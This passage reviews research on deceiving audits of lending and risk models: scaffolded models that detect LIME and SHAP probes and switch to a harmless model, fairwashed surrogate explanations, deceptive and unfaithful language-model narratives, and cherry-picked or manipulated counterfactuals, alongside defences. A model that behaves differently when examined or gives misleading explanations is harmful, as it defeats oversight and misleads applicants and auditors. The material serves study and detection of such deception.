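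Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tested several data generators with LIME and SHAP. One generator uses an ensemble of decision trees and can either create records from scratch or vary the record of the applicant whose decision needs explaining. They also tested IME, another method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. IME was the most robust of the three methods and resisted the attack quite well even with its original sampling. Varying the applicant's record worked about as well for IME as its original sampling. One weakness is that the generators are unlikely to capture very strong dependencies between features, which the attacker's model can probably learn.

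Another approach keeps real background cases but chooses them more carefully. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues introduced Neighbourhood SHAP in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021). The method compares an applicant mainly with similar people. Mixing the features of two similar people produces fewer absurd combinations, so the detector has more trouble telling when the model is being explained. Carmichael and Scheirer accept that this weakens the attack, but they consider it unclear how good the resulting explanations are and whether they keep the mathematical properties that justify SHAP.

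Discrimination audits face a further risk when, for example, the applicant is a woman and all the similar people in the background data are also women. Exchanging her sex for theirs changes nothing, so SHAP gives sex a contribution of zero, even if the model explicitly rejects women. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where the reference person already had high debt, and a lender could cause it deliberately through its choice of background data. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend comparing the local results with the ordinary ones before drawing conclusions. Here, that comparison would show that sex has an effect across the whole population, and that the effect disappears only among the woman's neighbours.

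An auditor who knows the field can also rule out impossible cases by hand. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues that accepts such rules, for example that nobody can have worked longer than they have lived. This version was less susceptible to the attack, and a large difference between the explanations with and without the rules could reveal a scaffold. However, Carmichael and Scheirer point out that an expert must write the rules and that the method requires discrete data, such as income bands instead of exact incomes.

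Blesch and colleagues fill in SHAP's missing features with model-X knockoffs, artificial copies of the features built so that swapping any set of real features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. This helps the defender because a record that combines some of the applicant's real features with knockoffs of the rest follows the same distribution as real records. If the knockoffs were perfect, no detector could do better than guess, however much data the attacker had.

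Building perfect knockoffs requires knowing how all the features vary together, which an auditor can only estimate. The estimate is likely to be worst for unusual applicants, because there are few similar records to learn from. Baniecki and Biecek report that the method defended SHAP effectively, but they list only one credit dataset and a rule-based model for the experiments. Blesch and colleagues also used the method to protect global explanations based on SHAP.

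### Looking for decisions that do not fit

Carmichael and Scheirer leave the artificial cases as they are and check whether the model's decisions on them fit its decisions on real people. The auditor first collects real cases and obtains the model's decision on each. For every case the explanation program submits, the defence then finds the 15 nearest real cases. It measures the distance to those with the same decision, d_same, and to those with the opposite decision, d_other, and calculates

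score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

Suppose the model approves an artificial applicant at a distance of 4 from its approved neighbours and 1 from its refused neighbours. The approval scores 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which marks it as suspicious, while a refusal would have scored 0.8.

A scaffolded model uses one rule for real cases and another for artificial ones, so its decisions on artificial cases often conflict with its decisions on similar real people. The defence compares the two sets of scores using one number, the gap, which is larger when low scores are more common among the artificial cases.

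| Dataset | LIME, no scaffold | LIME, scaffold | SHAP, no scaffold | SHAP, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 would catch every scaffolded model without a false alarm. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. That range is very narrow, since the gaps typically varied by about 0.01 when Carmichael and Scheirer repeated the experiment. They also chose the range after seeing all the results, while an auditor has to set a threshold in advance for an unfamiliar model.

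False alarms may be more common in practice than in the experiments, where the models without a scaffold were one-line rules. Such rules work the same way on artificial cases as on real ones. A tree ensemble without a scaffold may behave erratically on cases unlike any in its training data, because nothing in training determined what it should do there. The experiments do not show how often such a model would set off a false alarm.

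The defence can also repair the explanation by discarding artificial cases with suspicious scores, generating replacements, and running LIME or SHAP on the cases that remain. In nearly every test, this exposed the sensitive attribute again. The exception was Communities and Crime with LIME and one decoy. There, the share of white residents became more prominent in second place but did not return to first, though the alarm still detected the scaffold.

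The method needs little data. On COMPAS it worked almost as well with a tenth of the real cases, and the gap became stable after about 1,000 artificial ones. But realistic cases can be expensive to collect, the owner of the model may charge for every submission, and an auditor who submits too many too quickly may arouse suspicion. An alarm also does not prove discrimination, since Carmichael and Scheirer note that a company might disguise its model for privacy or to stop others from copying it.

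### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) proposed in *SHLIME* that combining LIME and SHAP might be safer than using either alone, because the two fail in different ways. They first reproduced the COMPAS attack with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combined explanation's score on their accuracy measure stayed above 0.8 until the attacker's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, then declined gradually.

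Multiplying the LIME and SHAP explanations protects mainly against mediocre detectors, but in Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, the detectors built against LIME correctly classified about 99% of cases, counting real and artificial ones equally. Multiplication also fails if the attack reduces LIME's weight on race to zero, as in the COMPAS example, because the product is then zero no matter how much importance SHAP gives to race. An auditor who read the two explanations side by side would at least see the conflict.

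The product can also show the wrong direction for an effect. Chauhan and colleagues describe SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and the product of two negative values is positive. A feature that lowered the score in both explanations would then appear to raise it. Chauhan and colleagues have not yet checked how well the combination explains ordinary models, and they acknowledge that adding LIME might make the explanations worse than those from SHAP alone.

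### Explaining only recorded decisions

An auditor can avoid the problem altogether by submitting no artificial cases. In August 2026, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, proposed a method that needs only a record of real applications and the decisions on them. The team includes Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who introduced counterfactual explanations in 2017. Their program fits a formula that must predict the decision from any set J of known features:

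C(x) ≈ F( G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) ), summed over the features j in J

C(x) is the decision, and G reflects the best guess about an applicant when nothing is known about them. Each fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much the guess should shift when feature j is known, and F turns the total into a probability. During training, the program hides features at random, so each shift has to be useful whichever other features are known. The feature with the largest shift counts as the most important for that applicant.

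Without any information about an applicant, the probability that the biased German model approves them is about 69%. Knowing the applicant's sex makes the outcome nearly certain, while knowing their age or the purpose of the loan changes the probability little, so the method ranks sex first. The scaffold has no effect because the method never gives it an artificial case to detect.

Rawal and colleagues tested this on ten scaffolded models, each built to fool LIME or SHAP. The targeted program ranked the sensitive attribute first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception, and even there it ranked the decoy first more often. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive attribute first in more than 89% of cases for every model, and in all cases for six of them. It explained 100 German Credit decisions in less than half a second, compared with 32 seconds for SHAP.

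The test was easy because a feature that alone determines a model's decisions is bound to be the best predictor of them. When a model uses many correlated features, what predicts a decision may differ from what causes it. Rawal and colleagues give an example in which a model put a 30-year-old's risk of diabetes at 0.235. SHAP showed that the person's age raised the estimate, while Rule of Thumb showed that it lowered it. SHAP measures how the prediction changes when someone changes the age in the record, and Rule of Thumb measures what a person could infer about the prediction from the age.

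If a lending model uses postcode and ignores race, but the two are closely correlated, Rule of Thumb may still give race a high importance. The auditor can include race in the analysis even when the lender's model never receives it. This makes the method good at finding groups that do badly, including groups harmed through a correlated feature. However, it cannot establish that the lender used race itself, and a refused applicant cannot safely rely on its results to decide what to change.

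### Quality scores that miss the deception

An auditor who doubts an explanation might run a standard quality test on it. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (January 2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues checked whether such tests detect a scaffold. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different means.

The researchers examined two common scores for explanations. PGI changes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes, with a larger change counting as better. PGU does the same with the lowest-ranked features, and a smaller change is better. For each of ten scaffolded models, the researchers wrote explanations by hand that ranked the sensitive attribute, a decoy or some other feature first. A useful score should be better for explanations that rank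 the sensitive attribute first than for those that rank a decoy first.

PGU failed for seven of the ten models and PGI for three, so together they were wrong half the time. On German Credit, with a model built to fool LIME, PGI scored the false explanation higher (0.148) than the true one (0.032). Both scores work by altering real cases, as LIME and SHAP do, so the scaffold can classify the altered cases as artificial and apply the harmless model. The decoy is the most important feature in that model, so the quality test then confirms the false explanation.

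The researchers' own test, AXE, was right for all ten models. It takes the feature the explanation ranks first, finds the real applicants most similar to the applicant on that feature alone, and checks whether the model's decisions on them predict its decision on the applicant. On the same German model, the explanation based on sex scored 1.000 and the one based on the decoy scored 0.680. Predicting approval for everyone would score about the same as the decoy, since 69% of the applicants are men. AXE had the same advantage here as Rule of Thumb, because sex alone determined the decisions. With a subtler bias, the two scores would be closer.

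### Attackers who know the defence

A lender that expects an audit can read the published research on these defences, but researchers have tested few of them against an attacker who has done so. The clearest exception is the work of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, who simulated the attack for nearly every pairing of the defender's data generator with the attacker's, including pairings in which both used the same one. An attacker who knows the auditor's generator can train the detector on the kind of cases the auditor will submit. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on how closely the generated cases resemble real ones. The lender probably has an advantage, because it holds far more real applications than an outside auditor can collect.

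Baniecki and Biecek present neighbourhood sampling, hand-written rules and knockoffs as defences against the original attack, but don't mention any attacker who had adapted to them. Knockoffs have the best theoretical case, since perfect ones would defeat even an attacker who knew about them. However, a detector trained on knockoffs might recognise imperfect ones.

Carmichael and Scheirer assume the attacker doesn't know which explanation program the auditor will use or when the audit will take place. They also consider an attacker that notices many similar cases arriving in a row and applies the harmless model to all of them. They suggest shuffling the cases so that those based on different applicants alternate. This seems sensible, but they didn't test it, or test a lender that uses the scaffold only occasionally. They cite other research indicating that infrequent manipulation is hard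 to detect.

Chauhan and colleagues did not build a detector against their combined method, and they say this prevents a fair comparison with LIME and SHAP. Each way of combining the two programs would need its own detector.

The tests of Rule of Thumb and AXE used scaffolds designed for LIME and SHAP. The near-perfect results confirm that methods without artificial cases are immune to this attack, but they are weak evidence of how those methods would perform against a lender that prepared for them. To deceive them, that lender would have to either change its decisions on real applicants, and so give up some of the discrimination it wanted to hide, or tamper with the records the auditor receives. Tampering is the more serious danger because the lender normally supplies those records. An auditor can reduce the risk by checking a sample of the records against the decision letters applicants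 received.

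## A second model that speaks for the first

A scaffolded model hides its bias by behaving differently when someone examines it. A lender can get a similar result without altering its decision model, by building a surrogate model that closely imitates the decisions but looks fairer, and presenting the surrogate as the explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how to do this systematically in *Fairwashing*. In their scenario, a group complains of discrimination, an auditor asks the company to explain its decisions about them, and the company chooses which explanation to give.

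### Choosing the fairest imitation

The surrogates in this study are rule lists, chains of if-then rules that anyone can read. For example, a list might refuse everyone with more than two late payments, approve those remaining who earn over £40,000, and refuse the rest. Many lists imitate a complex model about as well as each other, but some treat men and women more equally than others, so a dishonest company only has to find one that makes its model look fairer than it is.

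The search weighs a surrogate's fidelity, the share of people for whom it repeats the model's decision, against its unfairness. For a surrogate c and a person x,

unfairness = | P(c(x) = 1 given s = 1) − P(c(x) = 1 given s = 0) |

Here 1 is the favourable decision and s marks which of two groups a person belongs to. Unfairness is therefore the gap between the groups' approval rates, and a gap of zero means demographic parity. The program looks for lists that minimise

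(1 − β) · (1 − fidelity) + β · unfairness + λ · K

where K is the number of rules and λ penalises long lists. The company sets β according to how much it wants to look fair. Suppose one list has a fidelity of 0.95 and an unfairness of 0.15, and another of the same length has 0.90 and 0.05. With β at 0.1 the first list scores better (0.060 against 0.095), and with β at 0.5 the second does (0.075 against 0.100).

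Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two datasets. Adult Income contains census records of 32,561 Americans, and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000. The other dataset contains 6,167 criminal records from Florida, and the model predicts who will reoffend. Both models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. For each dataset, the researchers ran the search with 12 combinations of β and λ, generating 50 lists each time. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model and picked the one with the highest fidelity.

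| Data | Groups | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Recidivism | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They then used a separate auditing program to rank the features by influence. On the income data, sex ranked second in the real model and last in the surrogate. On the criminal records, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

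The income result is more worrying. In principle, the company could lower that gap from 0.13 to 0.058 by changing the decisions for 7.2% of the smaller group, which is at most 3.6% of everyone. But the surrogate disagreed with the model in 9.2% of cases, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the simplicity of rule lists and would also appear in a surrogate built honestly. The recidivism surrogate is much less convincing, because it would contradict the decisions that a quarter of the complainants received.

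A company that answers one complaint at a time can avoid such contradictions, because the surrogate then has to match the decision for only one person and look fair among that person's nearest neighbours. On the income data, the search found a surrogate with zero unfairness for each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction. This result is limited, since a rule that refused everyone in the neighbourhood would also match the woman's refusal and have zero unfairness, but it does show that a single applicant can check very little.

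### New people and new models

A surrogate built to satisfy one group of complainants might fail on the next group. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four datasets, with four kinds of decision model and three kinds of surrogate. The study looked for the surrogate that best matched the model's decisions while staying within a set limit on unfairness. Logistic regression surrogates with at most half the model's unfairness still matched more than 92% of decisions on the income data, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Taiwanese credit card defaults.

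The credit card data are the closest to lending, but they contained little unfairness to hide. The approval gap between men and women was only two or three percentage points, so halving it concealed about one point. The evidence that fairwashing can hide a large gap comes mainly from the income and criminal records.

The surrogates worked about as well on people the company had not seen when it built them. Building a surrogate under a fairness limit is the same task as training a fair model, and a model trained on enough people usually works on similar people. An auditor who assembles a second group of complainants will therefore catch only the more poorly built surrogates.

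Many surrogates also worked for other models. One that matched 95% of a neural network's decisions on the income data matched 93% to 95% of the decisions of three tree ensembles. The models were trained on the same data and had similar accuracy, so they probably made the same decisions for most people anyway. Some surrogates exceeded the unfairness limit when the researchers applied them to another model. Still, a lender that updates its model could often keep showing the old surrogate, and nobody could detect this from the change in fidelity.

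Since fidelity reveals so little, the 2021 paper proposes a different measure of risk. For a required level of fidelity, say 95%, a program searches for the surrogates with the lowest and highest unfairness. If even the fairest is nearly as unfair as the decision model, the company has little room to fairwash. The range was wider on the income data than on COMPAS, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on the income data. The measure shows how much unfairness a company could hide, but not whether it has hidden any. An auditor could also check where the company's own surrogate falls, since an honest search for fidelity would rarely land at the bottom of the range.

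### Comparing the errors in each group

A false surrogate has to make errors somewhere, and the 2021 paper suggested that its fidelity might be low within particular subgroups. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a test.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The two surrogates below each match 90% of its decisions.

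| | Model | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Women approved | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Unfairness | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Fidelity for men, for women | – | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| Model's approvals repeated, men and women | – | 90%, 90% | 83%, 100% |
| Model's refusals turned into approvals, men and women | – | 10%, 10% | 0%, 17% |

Fidelity within each group cannot distinguish the two surrogates here, because both make ten errors among the men and ten among the women. But the fairwashed surrogate's errors all go one way in each group. It refuses ten men whom the model approved and approves ten women whom the model refused. The test by Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore compares each kind of error between the groups. It combines the differences into one number, the divergence, and raises an alarm when this exceeds a threshold.

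The honest surrogate in the example also understates the model's unfairness. When both kinds of error are equally common in the two groups,

surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F)

where T is the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate repeats and F is the share of its refusals that the surrogate turns into approvals. Here this gives 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16. The gap shrinks whenever T is below 1 or F above 0, so even an honest surrogate will normally make an unfair model look somewhat fairer. An auditor can't treat every understatement as fraud.

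In the experiments, the divergence rose as the surrogates became more deceptive. For decision trees imitating a random forest on COMPAS, halving the approval gap quadrupled the divergence. Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a company that knows about the test and searches for the fairest surrogate that would pass. With the threshold at 0.2, the company could present a model with a gap of 0.214 as perfectly fair. With the threshold at 0.1, the fairest surrogate it could find had a gap of 0.107, so the company could still hide half the unfairness. An auditor who tightens the threshold further will start to accuse honest companies, and the right level differs between models and datasets.

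Small groups make the comparison unreliable. If the model approved 30 women and the surrogate repeats 90% of those approvals, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so chance could produce much of the difference in the example.

The test also requires each person's decision and group. An auditor who has both can compare approval rates directly and find the 0.20 gap without a surrogate. The test adds evidence about whether the company slanted the explanation, which matters if the auditor has to judge the company's honesty as well as its model.

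The test cannot detect one kind of deception at all. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a surrogate can mislead even with perfect fidelity. In their proof, two features always have the same value, but the model uses the forbidden one while the surrogate uses the permitted one. Every decision matches, so there are no errors to compare. Real features are rarely identical, but a surrogate that uses postcode in place of race, as in the earlier example, comes close. It reproduces the approval gap accurately but hides the reason for it.

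Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that fairwashing is an inherent risk of every post-hoc explanation, and that no post-hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. This is persuasive when the concern is that a model's real reasons are hidden, but it matters less when the concern is unequal approval rates.

### What people believe

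Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations persuade people. They used records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail and recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions. The students first chose which features a model should and should not use. They all rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

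The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They built three surrogates for it, each with a fidelity between 97% and 99%. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
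|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Shown | Absent | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Surrogate | Absent | Absent | 70% |
| Surrogate | Absent | Shown | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender accounted for most of the increase. Only about ten students saw each version, so the rise from 70% to 88% could be chance, but the jump from about 10% to 70% is too large to be. The effect appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. They had also tailored the surrogates to these students' stated preferences, which a lender could do only roughly for its customers or supervisors.

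The other six students could question the model interactively, for example about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that part of the danger comes from letting the company choose which questions the explanation answers.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested a different deception, in which the explanation supports a false report of the model's decision. Their banking example is an employee who dislikes an applicant, refuses the loan, and invents an explanation that blames the model. In the film-review experiment mentioned earlier, a program classified each review as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported its answer. In some cases the researchers reported the opposite classification and highlighted the words that supported it. This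 is often possible because even an enthusiastic review may contain some criticism.

The researchers recruited 200 people online and excluded those who answered in under five seconds per question or gave the same answer every time. The remaining 140 each judged 25 reviews, rating their agreement that the classification was correct from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.74 for true reports and 3.58 for false ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny, even though participants, unlike a refused applicant, could check the answer by reading the review.

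The participants always saw an explanation, so this experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the classification. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes a later experiment that could. In it, 1,192 people rated true and false news headlines. Some saw only a deceptive classification, while others also saw a deceptive explanation written by a language model, a program trained to generate text. The deceptive systems that gave explanations convinced people more than honest systems did. Rating headlines is very different from making loan decisions, but the finding supports the concern that a false answer does more harm when it comes with a fluent false reason.

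Schneider and colleagues also tried to detect deceptive explanations automatically. Programs trained on labelled examples recognised heavily altered explanations more than 90% of the time, but their success rate on slightly altered ones rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler check can reveal that an explanation omits a feature. If two applicants differ only in sex and receive different decisions, sex mattered, whatever the explanation shows. This would catch even a surrogate with near-perfect fidelity. However, an auditor will seldom find two such applicants unless the lender allows invented ones, which a scaffolded model could detect.

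### Decisions put into words by a language model

Few applicants can read a rule list, and even fewer can read a table of SHAP values. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into prose for call-centre staff, relationship managers and compliance officers. Like a surrogate model, the language model had no role in the decision, and its explanation may be plausible without being faithful.

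In August 2026, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reported an audit of such a system. The researchers trained an ensemble on 32,581 loan applications and averaged the SHAP and LIME values for each applicant. They then passed the four strongest factors to Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, each with a plus or minus sign showing whether it raised or lowered the risk. They instructed the model to write two or three sentences naming at least three factors, and made it always choose the most probable next word so that the same input gave the same text.

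The audit checks whether each narrative names only factors that were supplied, gives each factor the right direction, and includes the strongest one. The audited applicant was a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The ensemble put the probability of default at 94%.

| Factor | Attribution | In the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Missing |
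| Renting a home | Positive | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The narrative failed all three checks. It reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named. It also included age, which was not among the four factors supplied, and left out the loan size, which had almost three times the influence of any other factor. An applicant who believed the narrative might try to earn more or drop the business plan, when the obvious remedy was to ask for a smaller loan.

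The paper blames the language model's preconceptions, for instance that young borrowers and new ventures are risky. This cannot explain the error about income, because the usual preconception is that a good income lowers risk, and the attribution also showed income lowering it. More likely, the language model took the high risk as given and presented everything it mentioned as a reason for it. General knowledge would not have helped it much with income anyway, because income pushed the risk in its more common direction for only 53 of 100 applicants.

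Even a narrative that passed all three checks could mislead. The ensemble relied heavily on the loan's grade, an internal rating that already reflects past defaults, so the record of past defaults ranked only 16th of 17 features. A narrative faithful to the model would mention the grade but leave out the past defaults it reflects.

The audit covers one applicant and one small language model, so it gives no error rate. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) reported error rates in November in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They had five language models write narratives from the three strongest SHAP features for each of 100 refused applicants from German Credit, and did the same with three datasets on education and employment. Another language model extracted the statements from each narrative so that a program could compare them with the SHAP values. In a manual check, 94 of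 100 extractions were entirely correct. These are the results for German Credit.

| Language model | Right direction | Right order of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Even in the best result, about six of 300 statements gave the wrong direction, while GPT-4o mini reversed the direction in roughly 120. More expensive models did better, so a lender that chooses a small model to save money would produce many more false letters.

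In 86% of the wrong directions across all four datasets, the narrative presented a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal. This supports the explanation above for the August case. Such errors are easy to make on German Credit because some features that sound bad, such as a "critical" credit history or having no checking account, lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described these features correctly.

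GPT-4o mini correctly identified the main reason for 65% of women and 90% of men. It tended to name the checking account whatever the SHAP values were, and the checking account was the main reason less often for women. Hiding the applicant's sex from the language model wouldn't fix this, because the error came from other features that differed between the groups. The two most accurate models showed no such differences in faithfulness.

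A lender can catch many of these errors before sending the letter. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a second step extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the draft, compares them with the SHAP table, and returns any mismatches for correction. The August paper recommends using a fixed template if a narrative fails its checks. But these checks only establish that the letter agrees with the table, so if a scaffolded model produced a deceptive table, a letter that repeats it accurately will pass.

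When the language model itself makes the credit decision, its explanation of that decision also needs checking. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats such explanations as unverified and compares them with SHAP values computed from the model's decisions. A mismatch shows that at least one of the two is wrong, but doesn't show which.

### Unfaithful or manipulated

A narrative is unfaithful if it misstates what drove the decision, and manipulated if somebody arranged for it to mislead. The text alone seldom shows which. GPT-4o mini gave women less accurate reasons than it gave men. Nobody had instructed it to, but its errors were as systematic as deliberate ones might be. A manipulated letter can also consist entirely of true statements, if the lender has the language model name three real but minor reasons and omit the embarrassing main one. Checking whether the letter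 names the strongest factor would expose the omission, whereas checking only whether each stated factor helped or hurt the applicant would not.

Evidence of intent has to come from how the lender produced the letter. An auditor would need the SHAP table, the instructions to the language model and the rejected drafts, because a lender can pick the most convenient of several letters just as it can pick among SHAP runs. An error also stops being accidental if the lender discovers that its letters regularly give the wrong factor and keeps sending them because the true factor would prompt a complaint.

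## Advice to refused applicants that can be manipulated

Many refused applicants will treat a counterfactual explanation as advice, for example to earn more or reduce their debt. Researchers call a change that would lead to approval recourse, and they measure its cost as

cost = d(x, x′)

where d is again the distance from the applicant's record x to an altered record x′ that the model would approve. The distance represents the real effort only roughly. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that the features in a model do not match actions in the real world. For example, someone who changes jobs to earn more also goes back to zero years with their employer.

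The counterfactuals for one refusal can differ in how hard they are for the applicant to achieve. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. The model refuses her a loan but would approve any of these versions of her record.

| Version | Income | Sex | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
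|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

In the distance measure, a change of sex or job type counts as much as a change of €10,000 in income or five years in age. Version A requires the fewest changes, but version C has the shortest distance.

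### True but misleading

Suppose the lender sends the woman version B. The letter is true, because the model would approve her at 35 with a permanent job and an income of €30,000. But under version C she could have had the loan four years sooner and with €4,000 less income. The letter also omits version A, which suggests that her sex affected the decision. A counterfactual shows only that one set of changes would be enough. Applicants may assume that these changes are the easiest ones, or that they reveal the main reason for the refusal, but neither has to be true.

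*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes several reasons a lender might manipulate the advice it gives refused applicants. It might want to hide discrimination (fairwashing), or to deter people it considers undesirable by giving them advice that is harder to follow. It could also make money by recommending the change that leads to the most profitable interest rate. The lender can do all of this without making a false statement or tampering with the model.

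A lender can choose among counterfactual programs that give the same applicant different advice. Goethals and colleagues compared such programs on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only the bank account entry, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. Some programs also let the user list which features can change, so a lender can hide discrimination by leaving sex off the list. But applicants can't act on advice to change their sex, so an honest lender has a good reason to leave it off too, and the two lenders might send identical letters.

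### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking by the lender's own criterion. The lender's models and counterfactual programs can together produce a set of explanations for each applicant. A utility function ranks them, for example by how few features they change, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

rank(e) > 1

that is, if the lender had a better one by the criterion it was supposed to follow. If the woman's lender ranks by number of changes, reporting anything except version A is cherry-picking. The definition does not test whether the criterion is a good one, so a lender that rules out changes of sex from the start, as part of its criterion, is not cherry-picking.

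An auditor knows only the criterion the lender discloses. The woman's lender could look at all five versions, choose C because it leaves out sex, and announce that it always reports the closest counterfactual. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, and it makes cherry-picking hard to prove even when the auditor has a lot of access.

They tested this on the Adult Income data with a random forest and DiCE, a program that can generate several different counterfactuals. The version of DiCE they used changes features at random until the decision changes. The simulated provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

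With full access, the auditor has the code, the stated criterion and the seeds, which are numbers that fix the program's random choices. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor reran ten cases and found that some of the reported counterfactuals were not the closest. When the provider claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the same ten cases, because many explanations tied. Eight of the first 100 cases contradicted that claim. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would find nothing about four times in ten, while one who checked 50 would almost always find a contradiction. Larger samples help, provided the lender commits to a criterion before it sees the explanations.

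An auditor with partial access lacks some information, such as the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds and compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. One run in each pair could change any feature, while the other could change only the non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so it looked better by a standard measure of quality. An auditor who relied on such measures could easily attribute cherry-picked explanations to chance.

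However, an auditor with 500 explanations could also count how many change the applicant's sex. If none do, the lender has probably excluded it, and the auditor can ask why or submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex.

Refused applicants who pooled their letters would have only the explanations, which is the lowest level of access. Detecting manipulation is then nearly impossible, because nobody outside the lender knows what other explanations were available. An exception is when the letters contradict something the lender has disclosed about its model. For example, in a plain logistic regression, a higher income cannot help men and hurt women, because the weight on income is fixed. If the letters show that it does, the lender is using some other model.

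### A cheaper route for one group

A lender can also build the manipulation into the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, consider an auditor who checks whether two groups face similar costs:

| average cost for refused women − average cost for refused men | ≤ τ

where τ is the largest gap the auditor accepts. The manipulated model passes this test. But when the lender slightly alters the men's records before searching for counterfactuals, the search finds much cheaper ones. In one illustration, changing a man's age by half a year was enough.

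The attack exploits the way many counterfactual programs search. They start from the applicant's record and make small changes that each improve the result, until no small change improves it further. Where the search ends therefore depends on where it starts. The lender trains the model so that searches from real records end far from their starting points, while searches from the altered male records end close to theirs.

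The lender trains the model in two stages. In the first, it finds a small alteration δ and trains the model to be accurate and to approve refused men once δ is added to their records. In the second, it keeps δ fixed and trains the model so that the recommended changes are equally large for both groups when computed from unaltered records, and small when computed from the altered ones.

Slack and colleagues tested the attack with neural networks on the Communities and Crime dataset. The disadvantaged group was majority-black communities, and the favourable outcome was a prediction of low crime. The search could change all 99 features. Each program measures distance differently, so the distances are comparable only within a row.

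| Search program | Majority-black communities | Other communities | Other communities, altered | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
| Variant that favours few changes | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
| Variant guided by typical approved cases | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

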